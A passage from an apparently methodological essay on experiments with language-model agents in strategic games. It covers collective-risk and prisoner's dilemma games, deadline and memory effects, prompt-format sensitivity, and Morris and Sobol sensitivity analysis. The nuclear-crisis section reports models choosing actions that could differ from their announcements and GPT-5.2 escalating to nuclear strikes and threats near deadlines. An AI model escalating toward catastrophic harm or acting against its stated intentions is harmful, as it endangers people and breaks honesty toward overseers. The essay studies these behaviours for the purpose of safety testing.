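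A player who pays a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 for certain if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group therefore does best by paying nothing when the risk p is below 50% and by paying exactly 120 in total when it is above 50%. At a risk of 10%, for example, each player keeps 36 units on average if nobody pays, but only 20 if everyone pays the fair share.

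In 550 of the 3,950 games, Huynh and colleagues had six copies of one model play together at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100%. Another 900 games repeated some of these with other prompts or settings. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners, and in the remaining 1,500 two models shared the six places. The results for copies of one model, averaged over all levels of risk except in the first column, were:

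| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Four of the five models (all except Grok 4.20) contributed about the same amount at every risk above zero. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units even at zero risk. Caution can't explain that, although it might lead a very cautious player to contribute the fair share when the risk is low.

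Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's play shows that a fixed policy can be mistaken for an equilibrium. Almost all its copies paid 2 units in every turn at every level of risk. If the risk is at least 50%, this is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who stopped paying would cause the group to miss the target and lose more than it saved. A researcher who tested only a risk of 90% would see stable play, confirm that no player gains by deviating, and might conclude that the agents had converged. At 10%, the same play is not an equilibrium, because each player would do better by paying nothing. The model paid the same amount at both risks, so its play at 90% was an equilibrium only because that amount happened to suit the risk.

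Qwen3-235B shows what a longer game can reveal about such a policy. Its copies paid 2 units a turn for nine turns, after which the pool usually needed only one more round of equal payments. On the tenth turn almost all of them paid nothing and the group missed the target, although they had learned nothing new about the game. Someone who watched only the first nine turns would have predicted success. The model skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, which suggests that it was following the turn number.

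The experiments with scripted partners show that a fixed policy can still respond to the other players. For the same four models, the type of partner explained 69 to 92% of the variation in contributions across three types of script. Risk and its interaction with partner type together explained at most 5%. Play was optimal from start to finish in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best contribution was the fair share.

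The clearest failures came after the result was certain. If five partners never pay and the model pays 2 units per turn, the pool holds 12 units after six turns. Even if everyone then paid the maximum, it would reach only 108. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped paying at that stage, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 wasted another 12 and 11 units, respectively. Arithmetic errors may partly explain this, because the prompt listed all contributions but not their total.

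Three of the models usually answered correctly when asked which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet they played the same way at low and high risk. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered had a larger effect. With that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk, but they still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. GPT-5.6 Luna also responded to the level of risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%, so not all five models failed to adapt. A company might choose these models to run many agents cheaply, and two of them ran without a reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

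*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that language-model agents change their behaviour across turns and respond to incentives. But a model can respond strongly to what its partners just did and still ignore a number in the rules that should change its whole strategy.

Adaptation can also happen outside the game, if users keep the models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues simulated this using the payoffs they had measured. Agents occasionally copied a more successful agent, and new models appeared rarely, like the errors in the theory of equilibrium selection. Each model's policy stayed fixed, so only the mix of models changed. In a population of six, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, because whoever pays least earns the most in a game. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.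 In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

### What would count as adaptation

If a model follows a fixed policy, more turns show where that policy leads, such as to the collapse of the pasture. That may be well worth knowing, but it isn't evidence that the players are approaching a strategic equilibrium. Researchers need an intervention to tell whether players are approaching an equilibrium or following a fixed policy.

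One way to test whether players are moving towards an equilibrium is to change only the payoffs. If they are, their play should settle at a different point when the equilibrium moves. Huynh and colleagues did this by varying the risk, and most of their models failed the test.

Researchers can also replace the partners with scripts, which lets them calculate the best reply and measure how far the model is from it in each turn. If the model is adapting, the distance should shrink as it gathers evidence about its partners. A large distance in the first turns means little, because a model that doesn't know its partners may have good reasons to try cooperation, but it would be hard to explain a constant distance over 50 turns that way.

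A researcher can also disturb a game that seems to have settled. In the market game, the experimenters made one agent's opponent raise its quantity from 3.75 to 5.625, and the agent raised its own to 5. When the opponent then dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* interprets this as retaliation and forgiveness. The reaction is good evidence that the agent was responding to its opponent rather than repeating itself, but a fixed rule such as "match the other side" could produce much the same behavior. The test also doesn't show that the resting point is an equilibrium. If both agents were at 3.75 and only one switched to 5.625, it would earn about 32 for that turn instead of 28. Cooperation at 3.75 can be an equilibrium of the repeated game only if the opponent's later reaction costs the agent more than it gained by switching.

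Finally, agents need feedback to learn from. The pricing programs see their profit after every turn, but players in the collective-risk game find out whether the group has reached the target only near the end, and the agents in the study never saw the result of the lottery. They also started each game with no memory of earlier ones. The study therefore shows that most of these models didn't work out the best contribution by reasoning, but it can't show whether they would learn it from experience. A better test of learning would be 20 consecutive games at the same risk, with all earlier results in the prompt. If a model's contribution fell from 20 towards zero at a risk of 10% but stayed near 20 at a risk of 90%, it would be adapting to the incentives. If it stayed at 20 in both cases, the model would be following a fixed policy, and even 200 turns would have shown only the results of that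 policy.

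## Why a longer game is also a different game

The number of turns can change how players should play, as well as how much of the game a researcher can observe. In the 120-turn commons game, the best groups kept the lake full until the last few turns and then emptied it. Players who know when the game ends also know when it becomes too late for anyone to reward or punish them. Lengthening the game moves that point later, so a 12-turn run is not equivalent to the first 12 turns of a 120-turn run.

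### Known and unknown endings

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the clearest example of the problem. In each turn, two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other earns nothing.

Suppose both players know that the game has 15 turns. In turn 15, defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the other player has no later turn to retaliate. Both therefore defect. Nothing they do in turn 14 can change that, so they defect in turn 14 as well. The same reasoning, called *backward induction*, applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. Two rational players who expect each other to reason this way earn 15 points each, although they could have earned 45 by cooperating. The argument also applies to a game of 1,500 turns.

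It fails if there is no known last turn. Suppose the game continues after every turn with probability δ (delta), the *continuation probability*. A player using the *grim-trigger* strategy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against such a partner, a player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later turn:

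5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) turns on average, which is only two turns at this threshold. Rational players can sustain cooperation in that game but not in one they know will last exactly 1,500 turns.

A continuation probability δ above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Always defecting is still an equilibrium at any δ, because neither player gains by cooperating alone. If a player thinks its partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or to always defect, grim trigger is better only when δ is at least 0.6.

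People do not follow backward induction strictly. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) cites experiments in which people playing a game with a known end often cooperated early and stopped cooperating late in the game. This pattern alone makes longer games look more cooperative. Players who cooperate in every turn except the last two cooperate 33% of the time in a three-turn game, 80% in a ten-turn game and 98% in a 100-turn game.

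### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

A deadline may have a much larger effect than that on how language models play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the program gave each one a value of up to 1,000. Options that used tactical nuclear weapons started at 450, and threats of a strategic nuclear strike started at 850. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one.

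Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games in all. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and lasted 21.6 turns on average. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns written into their scenarios and lasted 11.1 turns on average.

Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline. It also escalated much further:

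| Scenario | Deadline | GPT-5.2's highest action | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transition | No | 175–450 | Lost 3 of 3 |
| Alliance | No | 125–250 | Lost 2 of 2 |
| Resource competition | Yes | 450–725 | Won 2 of 2 |
| Standoff | Yes | 850–950 | Won 2 of 2 |
| Regime survival | Yes | 725–1,000 | Won 1 of 2 |
| First-strike fear | Yes | 950–1,000 | Won 1 of 2 |

GPT-5.2 played one of the alliance games against a copy of itself. It never deliberately chose 1,000, the level for all-out war. In the two games where it reached that level, it had chosen 725 and 950, and accidents raised both choices to 1,000. Payne concludes that a model can seem restrained without a deadline and become very aggressive with one, so safety tests should cover both conditions.

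The change in GPT-5.2's actions is unlikely to be due to chance. Against other models, it reached at least 450 in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline (p = 0.018, Fisher's exact test). The win records are weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.06 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude on the same test. These two results are not independent, because the models played six of the games against each other.

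More games of the same design would still not show that the deadline caused the change, because no scenario in the table appears in both groups. A leader who fears a first strike or the fall of the regime has reasons to take extreme risks even without a deadline. GPT-5.2 also faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games but in only three of its eight games with a deadline. The difference in opponents can't explain the whole change, since GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline. Payne labels the two groups v11 and v12 in an appendix, so other details of the simulation may have changed between them.

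Payne acknowledges in a footnote that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the content of the scenarios. He argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests that the effect comes from the deadline. This argument is somewhat persuasive because the four deadline scenarios describe quite different crises. But there are only seven scenarios, counting the two versions of the power transition separately. If each scenario counts as one observation, even a perfect separation between the four deadline scenarios and the other three gives a p-value of 0.057, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

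The timing of GPT-5.2's escalation is better evidence. In a 12-turn standoff that it was losing, it threatened Claude with a strategic strike on turn 11. In a regime-survival game, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on turn 19, writing that it had to force a halt before turn 20. The stakes were the same throughout each game, so they don't explain why it escalated when it did. However, half of the twelve deadline games ended more than two turns before the deadline. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by turn 4, and GPT-5.2 chose 950 on turn 5. Fear of being struck first explains those decisions at least as well as a deadline seven or more turns away.

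The deadline probably contributed to GPT-5.2's late strikes, but its share of the difference between the groups is unknown. A researcher could measure it by playing every scenario with and without a deadline, and by changing the turn on which the deadline falls. If GPT-5.2 strikes on turn 11 when a game ends on turn 12, and on turn 19 when the same game ends on turn 20, the deadline is causing the late strikes.

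### A mistaken description of the horizon

Researchers can also be wrong about the horizon of their own games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play 400 games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, exchanging messages before each decision. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that each game had a random, hidden length of 7 to 15 turns and that the players knew the maximum. They later corrected the paper, because every game had lasted exactly 15 turns and the prompts had shown only the current turn number.

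The correction matters because a known maximum is enough for backward induction. A player who reaches turn 15 knows that it is the last and defects. Cooperating in turn 14 therefore brings no later reward, because both players will defect in turn 15 if the game continues. The same reasoning again applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1. The first version of the paper therefore compared cooperation against a benchmark of defection in every turn.

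Pechon-Elkins and Chun have withdrawn that benchmark. A player who knows of no maximum can reasonably expect the game to continue, and with these payoffs a constant 50% chance of another turn is enough to sustain cooperation. Excluding invalid answers, the models cooperated in about 95% of the first two turns and about 90% of turns 11 to 15. Under the original description, this would have been a failure to reason backwards from the end, but it may have been rational under the real conditions. Whether it was depends on how long the models expected the game to last, which the prompts did not specify.

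Cooperation in the original data also fell to 76% as the games went on, but most of the decline came from a single model, Kimi K2. Its hidden reasoning often used up the 1,024-token limit, so it returned an empty answer, which the program recorded as a defection. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's turns. The resulting decline could be mistaken for players reacting to an approaching end.

### Whether models respond to the horizon

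In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether a stated horizon changes how models play. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model each received 20 tokens per turn and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group gained from a contribution but the contributor lost. One prompt described a game of ten turns, and another described a game with an 80% chance of continuing after each turn.

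In theory, players can sustain more cooperation in the second version, although it lasts only five turns on average. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 tokens per turn. A player who keeps its 20 tokens earns 44 once, then 20 per turn after the others stop contributing. Here too, a grim-trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the probability of another turn is at least 0.5, well below the stated 0.8.

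The largest model trained to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in the open-ended version, depending on the temperature. Smaller models and models without that training played the same way in both versions. Even the largest model contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final turn, at every temperature but one. In a comparable experiment with people, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per turn.

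Teo concludes that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation but doesn't reason backwards from the last turn. The results fit that reading, but the two prompts differed in wording as well as incentives. A cleaner test would use prompts that differ only in whether they state a 20% or an 80% chance of another turn, since full contribution is an equilibrium at 80% but not at 20%. The test of the final turn may also be flawed, because the sample prompt in the appendix announces ten turns, lists the results of two and then calls the next one final. If the models received prompts like that, the contradiction could explain why they didn't react to the final turn.

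These results come from one older family of models, and Teo's paper is a working draft. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which cooperation collapsed in the last turn of finite games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* also reports a shift towards defection at the end of ten-turn games. A known end therefore affects only some models, so researchers have to test for this effect in the models they use.

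### Longer games mean longer prompts

Unlike human players, language models usually get a longer history in their prompts each turn. If cooperation falls between turn 10 and turn 100, the approaching end of the game or the growing history could be the cause.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately varied how much history the agents could see, showing them the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns. Copies of seven open models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other. The prompt always stated a 99% chance of another turn, and a run could last up to 500 turns. Each setting had three runs.

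Without any history, most models cooperated little, since they could not respond to what their partners had done. Cooperation was usually highest when the agents saw up to five turns. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, it then declined as the visible history grew. In the other ten, by the researchers' count, it stayed at 95% or more. The table shows four examples, with the mean cooperation rate and the standard deviation over three runs in percent:

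| Model and game | 2 turns visible | 10 turns | 40 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1 ± 1.8 | 23.4 ± 2.2 | 12.3 ± 2.3 | 20.6 ± 15.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 63.1 ± 3.3 | 57.1 ± 6.0 | 45.8 ± 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, traveler's dilemma | 92.8 ± 7.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 34.2 ± 46.6 | 12.6 ± 15.4 |

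Three runs are enough to establish the largest effects but not to measure them well. GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 92% to 21% is clear, but the 95% confidence interval for its size extends down to 34 percentage points. Llama-4-Scout's fall from 83% to 46% with 80 visible turns is not significant by itself (p = 0.12) because the runs differed so much, but its smaller fall to 57% with 40 visible turns is significant (p = 0.02). GPT-OSS-120B's average of 34% with 40 visible turns probably combines one cooperative run with two that collapsed. If so, the true share of cooperative runs could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The general pattern is more certain than any of these figures because it appears in many models and games.

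A researcher could easily mistake an effect of memory for an effect of the horizon. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 85% of turns when it was shown three past turns and in 23% when it was shown ten, although the rules and the stated chance of another turn were the same. Someone who extended an ordinary game from three turns to ten might see a similar drop and attribute it to the longer horizon.

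Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of the history mattered by keeping 80 turns in the trust game's prompt but replacing 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. A long record of defections therefore prevents cooperation, even though a long prompt alone does not. The experiment can't rule out a smaller effect of length, because all its prompts were equally long.

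A longer game also gives players more chances to create such a record. Suppose each of two players defects by mistake in 1% of turns and neither ever forgives. About 82% of ten-turn runs have no mistakes, but only 13% of 100-turn runs do. Agents with a short memory may recover because the mistake drops out of the prompt. In trust games between an agent that saw two turns and one that saw 80, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout, the gap was 28 percentage points.

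Written reasoning often strengthened the effect. In the game where the difference was largest, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 visible turns cooperated in every turn when it answered directly but in 6.9% of turns when it reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues' prompts stated that the games ended at random, but this may not have been true. The paper describes games of 500 turns and counts over 378,000 reasoning traces, which is 500 for each of the 756 runs in the main experiment. If the continuation probability had really been 0.99, the average run would have lasted about 99 turns, and fewer than 1% of runs would have reached turn 500. The models were still responding to the stated probability, so the comparison between memory lengths remains valid, but anyone who repeats the study needs to know which rule the program followed.

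### Adding turns without changing the game

If agents are told the probability that the game continues after each turn, and the program really uses it, they cannot know which turn will be last. A probability of 0.99 gives an average of 100 turns, but half of all runs end within 69 turns, about one in ten ends within the first ten, and one in twenty lasts more than 298. A researcher can draw the lengths in advance and use the same list in every condition, so that no condition gets longer games by chance. A short list is risky because a few shared draws can all be unusual, as the lottery draws were in Huynh and colleagues' game.

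Raising the continuation probability from 0.9 to 0.99 to get longer runs also gives players stronger reasons to cooperate. To measure such effects, a researcher can announce 10 turns in one set of runs, 100 turns in another and a continuation probability in a third, then compare the first ten turns of all three (using only runs that last that long). The players have had the same number of turns to learn about each other, so any difference beyond chance comes from what they were told about the end. Comparing turns 1 to 10 with turns 41 to 50 of the 100-turn runs shows how play develops while the end is still far away.

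The final turns of a game with a known end need a separate analysis. Aligning the runs by turns remaining shows where play starts to differ from the open-ended runs, so the researcher can report the average before that point separately. A three-turn game with a known end may have no turns before that point.

The program can show players only the last ten turns, which keeps the history in the prompt at about the same length from turn 11 onwards. But this also changes the game, because a player who can't see turn 5 can't punish anyone for it in turn 50. Some runs should therefore include the full history. If cooperation falls only in those runs, the growing history is the likely cause, but if it falls equally with both kinds of memory, something else is the cause. For a simulated race between AI companies, the full history may be more realistic, since real companies keep records of what their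 rivals did.

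## How parameters and wording change the result

With enough runs and turns, a researcher can learn very precisely how a game goes at one parameter setting, but not how the result would change with different parameters or wording. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98% of moves when the researchers described the agent's character in a paragraph, but in 23% when they changed the description to a bullet list.

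Suppose average cooperation varies between equally reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and cooperation varies between runs of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 30 points. After a thousand runs with one prompt, the standard error of that prompt's average is 30/√1000, or about 0.9 points. If the researcher uses the same result to estimate the average across all reasonable prompts, the standard error is √(20² + 0.9²), or about 20 points, because only one prompt has been sampled.

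The meaning of a changed result depends on what the researcher changed. Payoffs, stocks of compute and the risk of a disaster are quantities in the modelled world, and the score weights in the AGI race are similar. If the result changes with them, that may be the finding she was looking for. The language model, the agents' memory and the network that connects them are design choices, and several options are usually defensible. If the result depends on these choices, her claim holds only for some designs. Line breaks, bullet points and synonyms should not affect the result, because they change nothing in the modelled world. If they do affect it, the result is at least partly a product of how she wrote the prompt.

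### One character in three layouts

The bullet list comes from *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model played the prisoner's dilemma for ten turns, with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples (5, 3, 1 and 0) and 30 runs per condition. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns and adapts to gain an advantage. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table with labels such as "Goal" and "Style".

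Compared with the paragraph, the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In an October follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers published all three comparisons, in percentage points:

| Model | Paragraph to list | Paragraph to table | List to table |
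|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75 | −1 | +74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −78 | −14 | +63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −36 | −36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1 | −8 | −6 |

The table lowered DeepSeek's cooperation by 8 points, so the 1-point figure understates its sensitivity. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may react differently.

The three texts differ slightly in content. The list and the table contain a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", whereas the paragraph only mentions "staying competitive" in passing. Gemini cooperated equally often with the list and the table, so the extra emphasis may explain its whole drop in cooperation. It can't explain the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude, because the table restored most of their cooperation despite having almost the same words as the list.

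The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop is 62 to 88 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. With an average cooperation rate of 23%, the standard deviation could be at most 42 points, and only if every run were either all cooperation or all defection. Most runs therefore probably had cooperation rates close to 0% or 100%, and few were near 23%.

Runs split like this when one defection provokes another. Suppose neither player ever forgives a defection. With the paragraph, both players always cooperate on the first turn, but with the list, each defects on the first turn half the time. Both players therefore start by cooperating in 25% of runs with the list, and average cooperation over ten turns falls from 100% to 27.5%. A 50-point difference in first-turn cooperation becomes a 72.5-point difference over the whole run.

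Ye and colleagues call this growth "amplification". To measure it, they also had each model play against four scripts: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random and one that copies the model's last move. Replacing the paragraph with the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the scripts and 75 against a copy of itself. The effect also grew for Claude (from 32 to 78 points) and Gemini (from 7 to 36), but it shrank for DeepSeek (from 10 to 1).

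These differences may come from the prompts as well as from interaction. The prompt described a scripted opponent as following a fixed policy, but described a copy as a model with the same prompt framing, which could be a reason to cooperate from the start. Comparing only the first moves, before either player has seen the other act, would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

### Framing and the layout of the history

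In another experiment, Ye and colleagues kept the paragraph and the payoffs the same but described the game in standard game-theory terms, in moral terms (cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person), or in terms of risk. The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points over the standard wording. The largest gap between any two wordings was 9 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek and 3 for Claude, and Gemini's gap was not significant.

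The risk version changes the wording and also misdescribes the game. It calls cooperation safer and defection riskier, although defecting always earns at least 1 point and cooperating may earn nothing. A model that cooperates more under this version may simply be acting on that incorrect description.

GPT-5.2's cooperation also differed between the two control conditions, which the experiment was not designed to test. Under the standard wording, it cooperated in at most 80.7% of moves, since cooperation rose by 19.3 points from there and can't exceed 100%. In the layout experiment, it cooperated in 98.2% with the same paragraph and payoffs. The likely reason is that the layout experiment asked for a "reasonable action", while the standard wording asked the model to maximize its points. The difference of at least 17 points is almost as large as the largest framing effect.

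The layout of the history mattered less. The researchers showed the models past turns as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest gap between layouts was 6 points for GPT-5.2, 3 for Claude, 14 for Gemini and 1 for DeepSeek. Only GPT-5.2's gap was statistically significant, but Gemini's was more than twice as large, so it is unclear whether Gemini is sensitive to layout.

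### An echo chamber of a hundred agents

Ye and colleagues also simulated a small social network in which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent has a short biography and an opinion that never changes, so the simulation can show who interacts with whom but not whether opinions become more extreme. In each of 15 turns, about 30% of the agents become active. They see up to five recent posts from their neighbours, then write a post, repost, reply or stay silent.

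The first outcome measure is the share of reposts and replies that stay within one opinion group (opponents, neutrals or supporters). The second, *assortativity*, corrects this share for chance:

assortativity = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The expected share accounts for how many interactions each group sends and receives. If 54% of interactions stay within a group and chance alone would produce 39%, assortativity is 0.15/0.61, or about 0.25. A value of 0 means opinion has no effect on the choice of partner.

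The May paper compares three networks that connect like-minded agents to an increasing degree. With GPT-5.2, assortativity was 0.14, 0.25 and 0.29, and the share of interactions within a group was 46%, 54% and 54%. The paper treats 50% as the threshold for an echo chamber, so only the two more clustered networks qualify. With three groups, however, 50% has no special meaning, since chance would produce 33% if the groups were equally large and active. The assortativity of 0.14 shows that agents in the least clustered network already favoured their own group.

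The researchers then gave the best-connected positions to opponents, supporters, a mixture or random agents. Between 69% and 76% of interactions stayed within a group, and assortativity did not differ significantly. These networks were about as clustered as the middle one in the previous comparison, where only 54% of interactions stayed within a group. Networks with similar clustering can therefore produce quite different results. Thirty runs on one network give a good estimate for that network, but a claim about clustering in general needs several networks at each level.

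For the October study, the researchers rewrote each agent's profile from a bullet list into prose. The table compares paired runs with the two formats:

| Model | Same action | Same target | Change in interactions aimed at other groups | Change in assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.7% | 55% | +5.2 points | −0.194 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 59% | −0.9 points | −0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 61% | +2.3 points | −0.035 |
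| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 14% | −7.4 points | −0.023 |

When the format of the profiles changed, GPT-5.2 almost always chose the same type of action but often chose a different person to reply to or repost. This lowered assortativity by 0.194, a larger effect than changing the society itself had in May, when the least and most clustered networks differed by 0.145.

The shares of matching targets are harder to interpret. Once two runs diverge, agents see different posts and can't choose the same targets, whatever the format. Two runs with the same format would also differ, and the researchers would need to measure that difference to know how much of the mismatch comes from the rewriting.

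The two studies also disagree about GPT-5.2. In May, showing agents ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chamber (assortativity rose from 0.247 to 0.277), while activating 50% of agents per turn instead of 30% had no significant effect. In October, the number of posts had no significant effect (+0.001), but the activation rate did (+0.068). Each study had 30 runs per condition, yet someone who relied on only one of them would have been wrong about the effect of at least one of these settings in the other.

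### Whitespace and minor wording

Researchers had seen such problems earlier with single decisions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, December 2024) compared language-model agents with classical models of how opinions spread. In the simplest of these, each agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbours. The program turned numerical opinions into posts, let each agent read its neighbours' posts and update its view, and turned the new view back into a number. Because the classical model supplies the correct number, the researchers could measure each prompt's error. They found that the error depended strongly on the prompt, even on minor changes in wording and whitespace.

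They measure sensitivity as the absolute difference between the average errors of two prompts, which can miss a large change. If one prompt makes every opinion 0.2 too high and another makes it 0.2 too low, both have the same average error, so the measured sensitivity is zero even though the opinions differ by 0.4.

Ye and colleagues add comparisons between model families and follow the effects of a changed prompt through whole games. Their case is harder than the opinion model, where a researcher can look for the prompt with the smallest error. No reference model determines how often two strategic players should cooperate, so she can't call a cooperation rate of 98% right and 23% wrong, and has to report both.

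### Why changing one thing at a time is not enough

All these experiments are *sensitivity analysis*, the study of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Hamis and colleagues distinguish local methods, which change one parameter and keep the others at their usual values, from global methods, which change all of them together.

Local methods are cheap, but they miss *interactions*, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. GPT-5.2 provides a striking example. Against the script that always cooperates, it earned 2.00 points more per turn with the table than with the paragraph. Cooperating with this script earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest difference possible. GPT-5.2 must therefore have always cooperated with the paragraph and always defected with the table. Combined with the results against a copy, this gives the following cooperation rates:

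| Opponent | Paragraph | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 98% | 97% |
| Script that always cooperates | 100% | 0% |

With the paragraph layout and a copy as the opponent, cooperation is 98%. Changing both the layout and the opponent reduces it to 0%, although changing only the layout gives 97% and changing only the opponent gives 100%. A researcher who tested only the separate changes would conclude that neither choice matters and expect about 99% after changing both.

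In the echo chamber, the effect of the feed limit may similarly depend on other settings. An agent with eight neighbours, 30% of whom are active each turn, has about five posts to read from the last two turns. If the feed covers only those turns, raising its limit from five posts to ten makes little difference. With more active neighbours and a longer memory, the same change could have a large effect.

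*Morris screening*, which the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991, looks for such cases at moderate cost:

1. Choose a random setting and run the simulation.
2. Change one choice, run it again and record the difference. Then change the next choice without undoing the first, and continue until every choice has changed once.
3. Repeat the procedure from perhaps ten random starting settings.
4. For each choice, calculate the average size of its effects and their standard deviation.

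A choice is unimportant if its effects are small everywhere. If the standard deviation of its effects is large, the effect depends on the other choices or on the starting value. In the example, changing the layout lowers cooperation by 1 point against a copy and by 100 points against the script, so the screening would flag the layout if it included both opponents.

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the outcome among the choices. The first-order index of choice i is

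S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Y is the outcome and X_i is the option selected for choice i. E[Y | X_i] is the average outcome for one option across all the other choices. The index is the share of the total variance in Y that comes from differences between these averages.

In the two-by-two example, if all four combinations are equally likely, the total variance is 1,814. Average cooperation is 99% with the paragraph and 48.5% with the table, and these two averages have a variance of 638. The layout's first-order index is therefore 638/1,814, or 35%. The opponent's is 31%, and the remaining 34% comes from the interaction between layout and opponent. The layout's *total index*, which includes the interaction, is 69%.

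These shares depend on which options the games include and how often each occurs. If 90% of the games were against copies, the layout's first-order index would fall from 35% to 7%, even though GPT-5.2 would play exactly as before. A researcher therefore has to report both.

The standard way of estimating Sobol indices uses two lists of N random settings. For each choice, the researcher makes another copy of the first list and replaces only that choice with its values from the second. With k choices, this takes N(k + 2) settings, and N is often around 1,000. For eight choices, the methods compare as follows:

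| Method | Settings | Total with 30 runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| One choice at a time, two options each | 9 | 270 |
| Morris screening with ten starts | 90 | 2,700 |
| All combinations of two options | 256 | 7,680 |
| Sobol indices with N = 1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |

Computing Sobol indices is feasible for a conventional simulation that takes a second per run, but not for most games between language models. Morris screening, or testing all combinations of the three or four most uncertain choices, is a more practical way to find interactions.

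### When noise looks like sensitivity

If a researcher saves money by making only one run per setting and trying many settings, every difference between settings also includes the random difference between two runs.

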